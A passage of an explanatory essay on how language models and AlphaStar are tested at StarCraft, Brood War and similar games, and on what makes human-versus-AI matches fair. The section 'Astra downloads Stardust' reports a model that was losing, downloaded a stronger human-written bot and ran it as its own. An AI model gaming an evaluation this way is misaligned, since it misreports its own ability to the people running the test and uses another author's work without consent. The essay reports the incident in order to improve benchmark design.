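AlphaStar's delay is shorter than 1.5 times its interval because it spent most of that interval waiting rather than computing. Language models fall throughout this range. Gemini typically took 3 seconds in ROAR, while GPT-6 Astra once took 145 seconds in LOLPlay.

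Suppose a scout sees an enemy army set out, and the army needs 40 seconds to cross the map. A model that answers in 3 seconds can make about a dozen decisions before the army arrives. One that answers in 10 seconds can make about three, and one that takes a minute can't make any.

Slow answers harm macro less than they harm control of units in battle. In Brood War, a main building needs a new order to train a worker only every 12.5 seconds, and one answer from a model can contain orders for many buildings. In a battle, players change what a unit is doing about every second, so an answer that takes 10 seconds is mostly useless.

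### What each remedy leaves out

The simplest remedy for a model's slow responses is to pause the game. In RTSGameBench, Kim and colleagues run the game for a fixed interval, then stop it until the model has answered, so that scores reflect the quality of decisions and not reaction speed. Orak, a benchmark covering several video games, also pauses StarCraft II while the model computes its answer.

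Pausing the game while the model thinks removes time pressure. The model never has to choose between a rough answer now and a better one later. It also doesn't have to neglect its base to watch a fight, because it can give orders for both before the clock restarts. Human players make these choices throughout a match, and a paused game can't measure how well a model would make them.

Another remedy is to script the micro. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TextStarCraft II, which gives the model a text description of its resources, units, buildings, research and any visible enemies. The model replies with orders such as "Train 5 Probes" or "Attack enemy base", and Python scripts work out the exact positions and targets. This means the game doesn't test the model's own micro, but micro still affects who wins, because the scripts determine how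 well the soldiers fight and run at a computer's speed.

TextStarCraft II also makes fewer calls to the model. The program collects several observations, has the model summarise them and plan, and extracts an equal number of actions. It then carries out one action per step, so the last is based on information that is a whole batch old.

Kim and colleagues shorten the list of orders further. Their program sorts soldiers into groups, and the model gives each group a destination and one of three commands: move, stopping to fight any enemy on the way; move without stopping to fight; or stop. The model can also give a group a branching plan, so that the group's next command depends on its situation and doesn't require another call to the model. The model is called early only when certain critical events occur. This helps a slow model greatly, but limits it to tactics that the commands can express.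 For example, it couldn't order one soldier in a group to step back between shots.

A planner and a controller can also run in parallel, with the slow model revising the plan while a faster program carries out the previous one. This is the only one of these remedies that needs no change to the game or its clock, but the plan is always somewhat out of date. If the planner takes 10 seconds, the controller is following a plan based on the map as it was 10 to 20 seconds ago. The result also depends on both programs, so a good controller can make up for a poor planner.

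A useful check for any of these systems would be to replace the model with a fixed list of sensible orders and change nothing else. The difference in win rate would show how much the model's decisions add.

### Scores against built-in opponents

TextStarCraft II is the oldest of these benchmarks, and the models tested on it are long obsolete. Each played 20 games against level 5 of StarCraft II's built-in AI. GPT-4 Turbo won 12, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro won 5, GLM4 won 4 and Claude 2.1 won 3. Ma, Mi and colleagues say that most of the models defeated level 5, but this is true only if winning a single game counts as defeating it. Two of the nine models in the results won more than half their games.

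The small models did surprisingly well. A version of Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the game, won 8 games, and one with 7 billion won 9. With 20 games each, neither result is clearly worse than GPT-4 Turbo's 12 wins. One explanation is that the scripts and the short list of reasonable orders left the models with decisions that needed only modest judgement. Fine-tuning on earlier games would also have taught the small models which orders tend to come next.

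Ma, Mi and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models against people in real time and report that the models played about as well as Gold-level players, who are ordinary amateurs in the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. The people had to control every soldier by hand, while scripts did this for the models. The result therefore shows how well the models and scripts played together, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the models planned like Gold players.

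*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* has models play a fuller version of the game. It supports all three races and requires the model to name individual units and exact targets in a structured format. The benchmark still makes the game state easier to read. It lists units next to their neighbours, because models have trouble working out from text which units are close together, and it groups routine workers into one entry.

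The accompanying agent, StarEvolve, splits the job between two models. The Planner writes an order such as "Build a Barracks", and the Executor turns it into an exact command. Checkers look for broken rules and send faulty output back for correction. Twenty steps of this loop cover 30 seconds of play, or 1.5 seconds each. Several calls to a language model would hardly fit into that time, so the game presumably pauses for them.

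The researchers averaged results over 60 games, 20 for each race, with both sides playing the same race. Against the built-in AI at level 6, DeepSeek-V3 won 73 percent of games and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B won 55 percent. The game could carry out 89 percent of DeepSeek's decisions but only 48 percent of Qwen's, an even larger difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on those of its own decisions that were followed by the largest gains in economy and army over the next 30 seconds. Its share of valid decisions rose to 86 percent and its win rate to 72 percent. It also won 73 percent of games at level 7, the hardest level at which the computer opponent doesn't cheat. Better strategy may explain part of this improvement, but Qwen would win more often even with the same strategy, because it could now carry out almost twice as many of its orders.

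Ahn and colleagues' hierarchical system from August 2025, described earlier, also reads the game as text. Its 82 percent against Zerg is the best of these StarCraft II results at level 7.

RTSGameBench is newer and gives models images as well as text: a minimap, close-up views and a written summary, all limited by fog of war when it is on. Besides the one-against-one games and mini-games described earlier, it has two-against-two matches, three-against-four matches and four-player free-for-alls. Built-in opponents and allies fill the other places.

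Kim and colleagues found that current models struggled where people succeeded, particularly when the models had to work with allies or deal with several enemies at once. This comparison is more informative than most because slow answers and bad aim can't explain the gap. The models had unlimited time to respond, and the game engine aimed for them.

The Red Alert benchmark *From Winning to Understanding* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, limits how many orders each model can give and uses fixed rules to carry them out. In 30-minute matches, the models face computer opponents with different styles and then one another. The benchmark also tests whether they follow a person's instructions, such as surrounding the enemy or keeping fragile units at the back. None of the six leading models tested was best at everything. Some managed the economy well but coordinated their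 soldiers poorly, and some followed instructions precisely but did badly against opponents that adapted.

| Benchmark | What the model controls | Time | Who plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II | Macro, attacks and scouting, by text order | One call covers many steps | Built-in AI; Gold-level human players |
| SC2Arena | Individual units, by exact command | 1.5 seconds of play per step | Built-in AI; other agents |
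| RTSGameBench | Buildings, production and groups of units | Game pauses for each answer | Built-in AI; people tried the same tasks |
| Red Alert | A limited number of macro and tactical orders | Infrequent orders in 30-minute matches | Scripted opponents; other models |

Two of these four have a human baseline, one from amateurs and the other from people playing short tasks. A smaller contest, IEEE WCCI's *MicroRTS LLM Competition* (2026), uses the simplified game microRTS and scores models against six reference bots on two small maps.

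### When the clock keeps running

In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, current models played 171 full matches of Brood War against one another in real time. There were probably 19 systems, each playing every other once, since that gives exactly 171 matches and 18 per system. Some of the systems are the same model at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how long it reasons.

| System | Won–lost | APM | Cost per game |
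|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, very high effort | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium effort | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Astra, low effort | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 9–9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

The best system issued about 12 commands a minute, while even slow human players of StarCraft II manage 30, so there is no need to cap these programs' command rate.

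Faster play didn't help Astra. It gave twice as many commands at low effort as at very high effort, but lost four games at low effort and none at very high. If effort made no difference, all four losses would fall to the low-effort version only about 5 percent of the time, so the extra thinking probably did help. Sol showed no such pattern, winning 12 games at low effort, 13 at medium and 11 at very high. Astra's opponents were also as slow as it was, which made thinking for longer less risky. A person who attacked early might well have done better against the very-high-effort version than against the low-effort one.

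Swerdlow noticed that older models tended to play the game as if it were turn-based, and lost their bases while they were still generating reasoning. Newer models took more account of the time, though not always. In one game, Grok 4.6 produced more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning but gave only six batches of commands in 43 minutes, and never made a soldier.

Some models won by exploiting this slowness. Running through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, they often sent a Probe, the Protoss worker, which costs 50 minerals, across the map to attack the enemy's workers. An experienced player would deal with one Probe almost without thinking. The opposing models often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime, which could stop their entire economy for a while.

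The same systems were much worse at building up an army. At five minutes, Astra had about 15 workers and 8 soldiers on average. A player who trained workers continuously from one main building would have added 24 workers by then. Astra also had about 240 unspent minerals, so a shortage of minerals wasn't the main reason it had so few units.

Codex often created separate sub-agents for running the economy, producing soldiers and commanding them, a version of the parallel arrangement described above. But the sub-agents rarely shared their plans. The one commanding the army had not been told that the others planned to gather a larger force first, so it sent every new soldier straight into an attack. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, the sub-agents worked together better and timed their attacks better.

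Swerdlow judged that no model played beyond a beginner's level, and that a beginner who built armed towers beside the enemy's base would have won every game. The low worker counts and the soldiers sent in one by one fit the first claim, since both are typical beginners' mistakes. The second claim is an opinion, because no beginner tried this. Claude Fable came closest to normal play. It usually tried to build an economy and reach advanced units, and it won one game with Mutalisks, the flying units that Overmind had used.

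Astra's perfect record therefore shows that it was the best of the systems that competed. They could all be far weaker than an ordinary club player, and Astra's wins over the others can't be used to measure that gap.

### Writing the bot instead

If a model writes a bot before the game, its slowness no longer matters, because the compiled program can read the game data and give orders on every frame, like any other bot. The model also has to write the micro itself, so the game again tests a skill that TextStarCraft II leaves to the researchers' scripts.

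LLM Skirmish (2026) ran such a contest in February, using a game based on Screeps, an online strategy game that people play by writing code. Each side starts with one soldier, three workers and a building that makes units, and wins by destroying the enemy's building. If neither side has won after 2,000 frames, the side with the higher score wins. Five models wrote scripts and played one another in tournaments of five rounds, reading the results and revising their scripts between rounds. Each model played 100 matches across all the tournaments.

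| Model | Won–lost | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85–15 | 1,778 |
| GPT 5.2 | 68–32 | 1,625 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39–61 | 1,427 |
| GLM 4.7 | 32–68 | 1,372 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26–74 | 1,297 |

To measure whether the models learned between rounds, the organisers played all 125 scripts against one another in 7,750 simulated matches. Claude's win rate was 20 percentage points higher with its fifth-round scripts than with its first-round ones. GLM's rose by 16 points, GPT's by 7 and Grok's by 6.

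Gemini's first-round scripts were the best of all and won 70 percent of their matches, but its later ones won 15 percent. The early scripts were about a quarter as long as those of Claude and GPT and mostly rushed the enemy with cheap fighters. Before revising them, Gemini read far more of the earlier results than the other models did, and the organisers suspect that reading so much text made its later work worse. They also note that the coding tool all five models shared may have suited Gemini badly.

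Its first-round success resembles ZZZKBot's in Brood War. A high win rate in a small field of bots may only mean that the other bots had an exploitable weakness.

### An hour to write a Brood War bot

StarSkirmish applies the same idea to Brood War and adds bots written by people. McPheeters (2026) published the first version in *StarSkirmish Bench* on 26 September. Each model gets one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++, using BWAPI, and all games are Protoss against Protoss on three maps. The model can compile its code, play practice games against bots of different strengths, and read records of those games. Its entry is the code it has when the hour ends.

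Ten models each wrote five bots, which played one another, nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots. Every pair met six times. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all these games and then converted them into a score. Let *G*(*R*) be the average win rate that Elo predicts for a bot rated *R* against the twelve bots not written by the models. The score is

100 × (*G*(*R*) − *G*(*R*_weakest)) / (*G*(*R*_strongest) − *G*(*R*_weakest))

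so the weakest demonstration bot gets 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written bot, gets 100. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first among the models. GPT-6 Sol came next, and these three were clearly ahead of the other seven.

### Astra downloads Stardust

On Friday 2 October, when the standings were less than a week old, viewers were watching bots by Astra and Claude play each other and Pluto, a bot written by a person. Models could evidently keep changing their code during this event, unlike in the benchmark. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that Astra was doing badly and, instead of improving its own bot, downloaded Stardust and ran that.

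McPheeters noticed quickly. In a post quoted in Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026), he said he was restoring Astra's earlier code "so its not contaminated" and letting it continue.

Spider's Web reports that a few hours later, by McPheeters' account, Astra's own bot could beat bots from the top tier. Europa Press adds that only Pluto was left to beat. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post from that Sunday in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid a score of 0–1000, and another two hours later in which he answered no. The quoted posts don't name the opponent. If it was Pluto, which seems likely, the accounts are consistent, because Astra could win games against other strong bots and still lose a thousand in a row to Pluto.

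Reporters documented that the model, which had the job of winning and access to the internet, downloaded a stronger program than its own. They interpreted this as cheating, and some attributed it to frustration. Whether the model disobeyed an instruction depends on what its instructions were. Stardust's author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen, does have a rule that applies here. On the bot's code page, bmnielsen's *Stardust*, he lets anyone use the code, but nobody may enter a fork (a copy that somebody else develops further) in a StarCraft AI competition without his written consent.

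The motive hardly matters for the benchmark, because any game Astra won with Stardust would have been credited to Astra but would have measured Nielsen's programming. The incident shows that when a model writes code for a test, the testers need to control what code it can access, just as they need to control what a program can see when it plays against a human.

### The standings since then

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reported new results on 15 October. In this version, the models have no web search or other internet access. They start from a bot that only mines, and are given the source code of the three demonstration bots and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps.

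GPT-6 Astra is now clearly first. GPT-6.1 Sol is second and costs little more than a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 follow, nearly tied with scores between 37 and 39. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is seventh of the nine models.

These scores are plain win rates, so they can't be compared with the September ones. Each model's five bots play 13 opponents, 18 games against each. Ten of the opponents are human-written, and the other three are the demonstration bots whose code the models could read. A bot that beat those three every time and nobody else would score 3/13, or 23. For a model with a score of 38, then, the win rate against the human-written bots is at least

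(0.38 × 13 − 3) / 10 ≈ 19%

The models' bots beat weaker human-written bots fairly often, so Europa Press's statement in early October that no AI had yet outdone a human's bot is right only about the best human-written bots.

Even Astra won only 7 percent of its games, or about 19 of 270, against the top three bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. PurpleWave came second in the 2017 AIIDE contest, though its author may have changed it a good deal since. McPheeters adds that real bot tournaments are much harder than these matches, which use only three maps with two starting positions each.

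Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 in October but not in September, when both models also took part. A change in the set-up may explain the difference. In September, every model ran in the same neutral software at high effort, while in October each ran in its own company's coding tool at the highest effort available. The October results are therefore a fair comparison of how well the products write bots in an hour, but weaker evidence of which model is better at it.

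Luck also affects the scores. Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Claude Opus. With a single run per model, Gemini could easily have finished well above or well below the two Claude models it tied with.

The number of practice games against the seven strongest bots predicted a model's score better than anything else McPheeters looked at. Astra, Sol and Gemini began playing these bots early in the hour, while still losing to them. Three of the weaker models rarely or never did. A model plausibly learns more about its faults by losing to a strong bot than by beating a weak one. But the sample is only nine models, and a better model may also be better at deciding how to practise. Claude Fable scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so strong practice partners aren't essential.

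### The human on the other side is a programmer

In StarSkirmish, a model competes with someone like Nielsen, who wrote a program rather than playing the game himself. Neither side's bot uses a mouse or a screen, and both can give orders far faster than any person. The game is fair between the bots because they have the same advantages, but it can't show how either would do against a human player under a speed limit.

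As a contest between programmers, this gives the human side far more time. Stardust dates from 2020, and Nielsen's code page lists 2,123 commits, or saved sets of changes, while the models have one hour. McPheeters names the time limit as one reason for the models' low scores and plans versions with much longer limits. A closer comparison would give experienced programmers the same hour, starting code and practice opponents. People might do quite badly, since an hour is very little time to write a working Brood War bot.

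The scores also resemble those of a programming test. Models that score higher tend to do better on olympiad programming problems in C++ and on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In October, the scores' rank correlation with a widely used index of general ability was only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only nine models.

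A model can know a good deal about how to win at StarCraft and still play badly, because it can't act on what it knows in time. Swerdlow judged Astra's live play to be at a beginner's level. When the benchmark gave it an hour to write a bot, its programs beat some of the competitive human-written ones. Bots of that general kind beat amateurs at Sejong in 2017. Nobody has had Astra play live against its own bots, but the bots would very probably win.

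Even beating Stardust would not show how well a bot plays against people. Nielsen designed Stardust mainly to play other bots, although people can play it too. A model whose bot finished above Stardust would have written a better tournament bot than one of the best programmers in the field. Testing whether that bot was also a better StarCraft player than Stork would require a match between them.

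## What counts as a fair comparison with humans?

There is no universally accepted standard of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers, so Vinyals and colleagues worked out AlphaStar's camera, action cap and delays with professional players and Blizzard employees, and had a professional approve the result. Other people have proposed different standards, and they can disagree about whether the same result is fair. Some want both sides to face the same limits. Some want limits only to isolate the skill a match is supposed to measure, and others think a program's speed is a real ability that needs no limit.

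### The same limits for both sides

Many players think that a program should see no more than a person and act no faster. Sport follows a roughly similar principle. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes a common view that a competition is unfair if one side gains substantially from something that shouldn't affect the game. Chess would be unfair if players who could lift more weight started with better pieces, but strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting.

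Canaan and colleagues also describe rules that Peter Stone and other researchers proposed for soccer between robots and people. The robots may not run much faster than a person and can communicate only through sounds people can hear. Stone's group wanted to preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots won, most people would agree they had won at soccer.

Critics of the December 2018 matches used a similar standard. In an Escapist column, *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Shamus Young (2019) disputed the claim that AlphaStar had won "without any game restrictions", because the terms heavily favoured it. He didn't mind the terms themselves, but he objected to statements implying that AlphaStar had played with humanlike limits on its speed. DeepMind had invited the comparison with human limits in its January announcement, which listed "superhuman capabilities" among the shortcuts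 behind the best earlier results.

Equal limits are hard to achieve because two players can match on one measure and differ on another. OpenAI Five had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, close to a person's, yet the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that it interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. Even a program that plays from pixels can judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell. Full equality could also require the program to use a real mouse with a robot arm, but the project would then be mostly about robotics.

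### Seven kinds of difference

Canaan and colleagues sort these differences into seven dimensions. The last column applies them to the version of AlphaStar that played on Battle.net.

| Dimension | Do both sides have the same… | AlphaStar and its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | information, in the same form? | Exact data within a camera view; a picture on a screen |
| Output | actions, speed and precision? | Capped commands; a mouse and keyboard |
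| Experience | time spent playing? | Roughly 1,100 years; at most a few years |
| Knowledge | access to what others have compiled? | 971,000 recorded games; guides, coaches and recordings |
| Compute | computing power? | One high-end consumer graphics card; a brain |
| Psychological | changes in performance from fear, fatigue or stress? | Only the people have these |
| Common sense | general knowledge that helps in the game? | Only the people have this |

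People usually have the advantage of common sense. Someone who has never played a particular video game will guess that coins are worth collecting and that a cracked wall will break if bombed, while a program trained from scratch has to learn these things.

Compute is especially hard to compare. Researchers could measure it in watts, neurons, positions searched or money, but a brain also runs a body, and nobody knows how much of its energy goes into the game. The comparison also depends on whether training is included. AlphaStar needed one graphics card to play, but training its league took about 17,000 chip-days.

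Trying to remove every difference between the human and the program leads to absurd results, whether the organisers help the human or restrict the program. If a chess program can look up openings in a table, perhaps its opponent should have the table too, and spare boards for trying out moves. Canaan and colleagues extend this reasoning until the human has a copy of the program and simply plays its moves. The organisers could instead ban every technique that looks like mere calculation, but all of a program's play is calculation. The paper concludes that a completely fair match would require a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, and that no win in a single game can establish human-level intelligence.

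A more workable standard would cover only some of the dimensions. Canaan and colleagues point out that contests between people usually regulate only input and output, for example with weight classes and drug bans, and treat the rest as skill. People praise a player who calculates further ahead or stays calm under pressure, though they may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. *When Are We Done with Games?* (2019) proposes much the same division for matches against programs, treating each competitor as a black box and comparing only the conditions under which they perceive and act.

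This makes the standard usable, but it doesn't cover practice or preparation, so the format of the match has to account for them. The paper considers format and concludes that AI had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because programs had beaten top professionals only in limited competitions and restricted versions of the games. It appeared in August 2019, two months before DeepMind published the Battle.net results. In those games, DeepMind's program was no longer restricted to a single race, but it still played single games against strangers.

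### Limits as experimental controls

Researchers who want to learn something from a match have a different reason to limit a program, which doesn't depend on how the opponent feels about the match. If a laboratory wants to know whether a program plans well, but the program also acts twice as fast as its opponent, a win could come from either planning or speed. A drug trial is hard to interpret for the same reason if the treated patients were younger than the untreated ones. Limiting the program's speed removes speed as an explanation.

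In a thesis, Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, accepts several measures of fairness but considers fairness important as a proxy for researching the correct problems. Choi doesn't treat superhuman play as a goal in itself. People made games around problems they find interesting, Choi argues, so changing how a player interacts with a game distorts it and may remove what made it worth studying. For example, observations crafted by experts can raise a program's score but make the method harder to use where nobody has crafted them.

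An interface therefore has to be humanlike, expressive enough to capture the game's complexity, and suitable for deep learning. These goals can conflict. For example, a list of units suits a neural network better than a screen image does, but it is less like what a person sees. Choi also observed that earlier papers had mostly tried to show that their own program was fair, often by discussing reaction times, and said little about why they had chosen their interface.

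*What is fairness, really?*, a blog post from a games research group at Tampere University, also treats competition as a measurement of skill, and unfair advantages as whatever makes that measurement less accurate. It defines unfair advantages as coming from outside the players. It is unclear whether a program's speed comes from outside, since fast hands are part of a human player's skill. To decide, researchers have to say which skill they want to measure.

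Once researchers have chosen a skill to compare, they don't need exact equality. To show that a program makes better decisions than people, they can cap its speed slightly below human speed. Nobody knows exactly how fast people are, but a program that is clearly slower than its opponent can't have won by being faster. If it loses, the cause could be either its speed or its decisions. To show that a program makes worse decisions than people, researchers can give it more time and better information than people get. If it still does worse, a lack of time or information isn't the reason. This approach avoids much of the difficulty that Canaan and colleagues describe, because a given claim usually depends on only two or three of the seven dimensions.

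### What a player knows and what a player does

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare adults with infants or animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing their distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does).

Babies stare for longer at puppet shows in which unsupported objects float, as if surprised, so they seem to know about gravity. Their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge, because they drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Sometimes a difference remains after researchers make allowances for such limitations. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak English, possibly because their throats can't make the sounds, so researchers taught one called Nim Chimpsky to use sign language. He learned some words and short phrases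 but never acquired the grammar, which suggests that he had difficulty with language itself and not only with speech.

Firestone gives three guidelines for comparing people with machines, each based on experiments with images:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a vision program misclassify it. Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to work on programs that saw through a model of the human retina. The altered pictures then often fooled people too, when they saw them briefly.
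- **Give people the machine's limits.** A program called a pattern of visual noise a crossword puzzle, which looks like a bizarre mistake. The program could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of such labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a task that suits it.** People recognise objects in small fragments of a picture until the fragment shrinks past some point, and then suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had chosen the fragments for people. With fragments chosen for the program, its accuracy dropped suddenly as well.

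All three have counterparts in RTS games. AlphaStar played through a camera view, which gave it one of the limits human players have. In RTSGameBench, people played through the interface built for language models, which gave them the models' limits. A language model can also read a text summary, which suits it, while its opponent looks at a screen, but researchers then have to check that both forms of the game contain the same information.

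Firestone mostly discusses machines' failures and warns against reading too much into them, but in StarCraft the distinction also applies to successes. AlphaStar's control of its Stalkers may have made its strategy look better than it was. Language models that lose their bases while still reasoning may have more knowledge of StarCraft than their results suggest. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to the question of how to compare such models fairly with people.

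Strategy may not be separable from reflexes at all. A commenter on Korzekwa's article wondered whether professionals in a tournament mostly carry out reflexes learned through practice, much like a program trained by trial and error, rather than thinking up new strategies. If so, limiting a program's speed would not isolate its strategic skill. But practised habits also include what to build and when to attack, and researchers can still compare the quality of those choices when both sides act at similar speeds.

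The validity standard is also easy to abuse. Whenever a program beats a human, someone can say that whatever the program did well was not the skill that mattered. The best protection is to specify before the match which skill it is meant to test.

### Speed as a real ability

Not everyone thinks a program should have to slow down. Haomiao Huang, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, argued in 2019 that AlphaStar's use of its advantages was good news. DeepMind wanted methods for complex problems outside games, where it is useful for a method to find a system's strengths and build a strategy around them. If a program balanced a power grid, nobody would slow it down to a human operator's speed. Canaan and colleagues agree that frequent actions and access to a lot of information could be very desirable in such work, even if they seem unfair in a game.

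Another commenter on Korzekwa's article responded to the complaint that a very fast program doesn't have to plan ahead or outsmart its opponent the way equally matched people do. The commenter wrote that the same would be true of an ordinary player facing a first-time player.

A match against a beginner is a poor measure of how well an ordinary player plans. Similarly, if a program can win on speed alone, its victory is little evidence of how it would do on a problem where speed isn't enough. The program may also have learned less about planning in training, since fast control can make many of the game's strategies pointless.

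An unlimited match is still a useful test of whether the whole system, including its speed, beats people at StarCraft. The result is misleading only when someone describes it as a win for better judgement, which was Young's complaint. According to an analysis in Game Developer the week after the January broadcast, AlphaStar could overcome the objections about its single map and high caps with more training. DeepMind's ladder results later that year largely confirmed this, although most of AlphaStar's opponents there were not professionals who had prepared for it.

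### Letting the players decide

If nobody can define fair terms, the organisers can at least ask the players. Professionals can readily notice an unrealistic advantage, and they have a reason to object to it. Sport settles many such questions by agreement. No theory of fairness requires a two-stone handicap, but when Shin Jinseo played KataGo with one, Go players could interpret the result because they knew how much of an advantage two stones give. Disputes are more likely when some of the terms are left unsettled. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, complained that he should have had access to its earlier games.

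AlphaStar's history is the best argument against relying on approval. DeepMind also consulted TLO and Blizzard about the December 2018 caps, and those caps allowed the bursts that players later objected to. People can't easily judge a limit before playing against a program that plays right up to it.

One expert's approval may also not represent the views of other players. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) found in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* that telling people about a superhuman game AI affects their trust and sense of fairness differently depending on expertise and context. A better procedure would have several professionals with no connection to the laboratory play practice games under the proposed terms and then suggest changes. Even then, agreement would only show that the terms were acceptable, and the match might still not measure anything in particular.

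The validity standard is the most useful of the four for a claim about strategy, because researchers can use it to decide which differences between the agent and human players need a limit. Professional players can help set those limits.

### Grok against T1

In November 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, challenged T1, the reigning League of Legends world champions, to play Grok 5 in 2026. The match would have tested the equal-limits view. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes two terms: Grok could view the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and it could react and click no faster than a human.

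T1 replied, "We are ready. Are you?" Sheep Esports reported that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, answered Musk with "Let's Discuss", and that most people expected T1 to win. In December, Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* (2025) reported that Faker, T1's best-known player, also expected T1 to win.

The camera would have made Musk's terms stricter than AlphaStar's in one way, since Grok would have received no game data. But a person has 20/20 vision only near the point they are looking at. If that area is two degrees across, it covers a spot about 2 centimetres wide on a monitor 60 centimetres away, or about 0.2 percent of a 24-inch screen. A camera that was equally sharp everywhere would let Grok read the minimap, every health bar and the items in the same instant. The first term could be interpreted as allowing this or ruling it out.

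The second term doesn't specify which humans it means, or whether "no faster" refers to an average or a peak. Neither term covers precision, practice, the number of games or how Grok's five players would communicate. T1's players have to talk to one another, while five copies of a program could share everything they see. The same issue came up with OpenAI Five, which Motherboard compared to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

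The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* still described it as scheduled for that year. T1 is no longer the champion. 유 (2026), in *T1은 BLG에 졌지만 '페이커'는 작년의 자신에게 지지 않았다*, reports that the team lost the world championship semi-final 3–1 to Bilibili Gaming on 9 November, ending a run of three titles. A match under these terms would also be far beyond what general-purpose models have shown in public. In LOLPlay, the best model completed a quarter of the short tasks against beginner-level bots.

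### What a report should state

Most of these disputes arose because a result came with too little information, or with a claim that nobody had tested. Six things would settle most of them:

| What to state | What would make it testable |
|---|---|
| The skill that the match is meant to measure | A result, named in advance, that would count against the claim |
| What the program sees, and when | Games with and without a camera limit, against the same people |
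| How fast and precisely it acts, including peaks in combat | Results at several caps, with recordings of the games |
| What it learned and practised beforehand | Games on a map that it has never played |
| Who the opponents were, and the format | A long series against people who know what they are facing |
| What scripts, the game engine or a stopped clock did for it | The same system with a fixed list of orders in place of the program's decisions |

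Reporting results at several caps on action rate is probably the most valuable addition. Suppose a program plays people at 11, 22 and 44 actions per five seconds. If it wins 58, 60 and 61 percent of its games, speed matters little in that range, and there is no need to settle the exact human limit. If it wins 35, 60 and 80 percent, the middle result depends mostly on the researchers' choice of cap.

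The number of games needed is manageable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two true win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

games at each cap. For win rates of 70 and 50 percent, this is about 90 games, as many as the final AlphaStar played on Battle.net in total. Three caps would take 270 games, or 45 hours of play at ten minutes each. The researchers would have to use the same pool of opponents for each cap, or compare ratings instead, because matchmaking on a ladder pushes everyone's win rate towards half. They would also have to train a version of the program for each cap. A program that learned to play at 22 actions would be badly prepared for 11, so an abrupt cut would exaggerate the effect of speed.

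The match format matters because single games can hide an agent's weaknesses. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its public games, but Canaan and colleagues note that one team beat it ten times in a row. Readers given only the overall win rate would not know about that team.

### Three results checked against the list

The table applies the list to the two main AlphaStar results and to RTSGameBench, which Kim and colleagues published in 2026.

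| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar on Battle.net | RTSGameBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Beating professionals, which DeepMind credited to better decisions | Rank among ladder players | Quality of decisions |
| Sight | All visible units; a camera in one later game | Camera view | Images and a text summary |
| Speed | One set of caps, with fast bursts | One stricter cap against people; others only between programs | Game pauses for each answer |
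| Preparation | One practised map | Four practised maps | General-purpose models with undisclosed training data |
| Opponents and format | Two professionals, five games each, with a new agent every game | 90 games against players who didn't know what they faced | Built-in opponents; people tried the same tasks |
| Outside help | None in play | None in play | The engine aims and handles other details |

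The December games show that AlphaStar could beat two professionals on one map under conditions that favored it. They don't test DeepMind's explanation, because that would require games at a lower speed, but outsiders such as Korzekwa could at least check the recordings.

The Battle.net result does much better, partly because its main claim was more modest and partly because Vinyals and colleagues published the recordings, the data, and the distributions of AlphaStar's speed and delays. But AlphaStar didn't play people under other limits on its action rate, on maps it had never seen, or in a long series against someone who knew it was a program, so the result doesn't show that it could compete with professionals who had time to study it.

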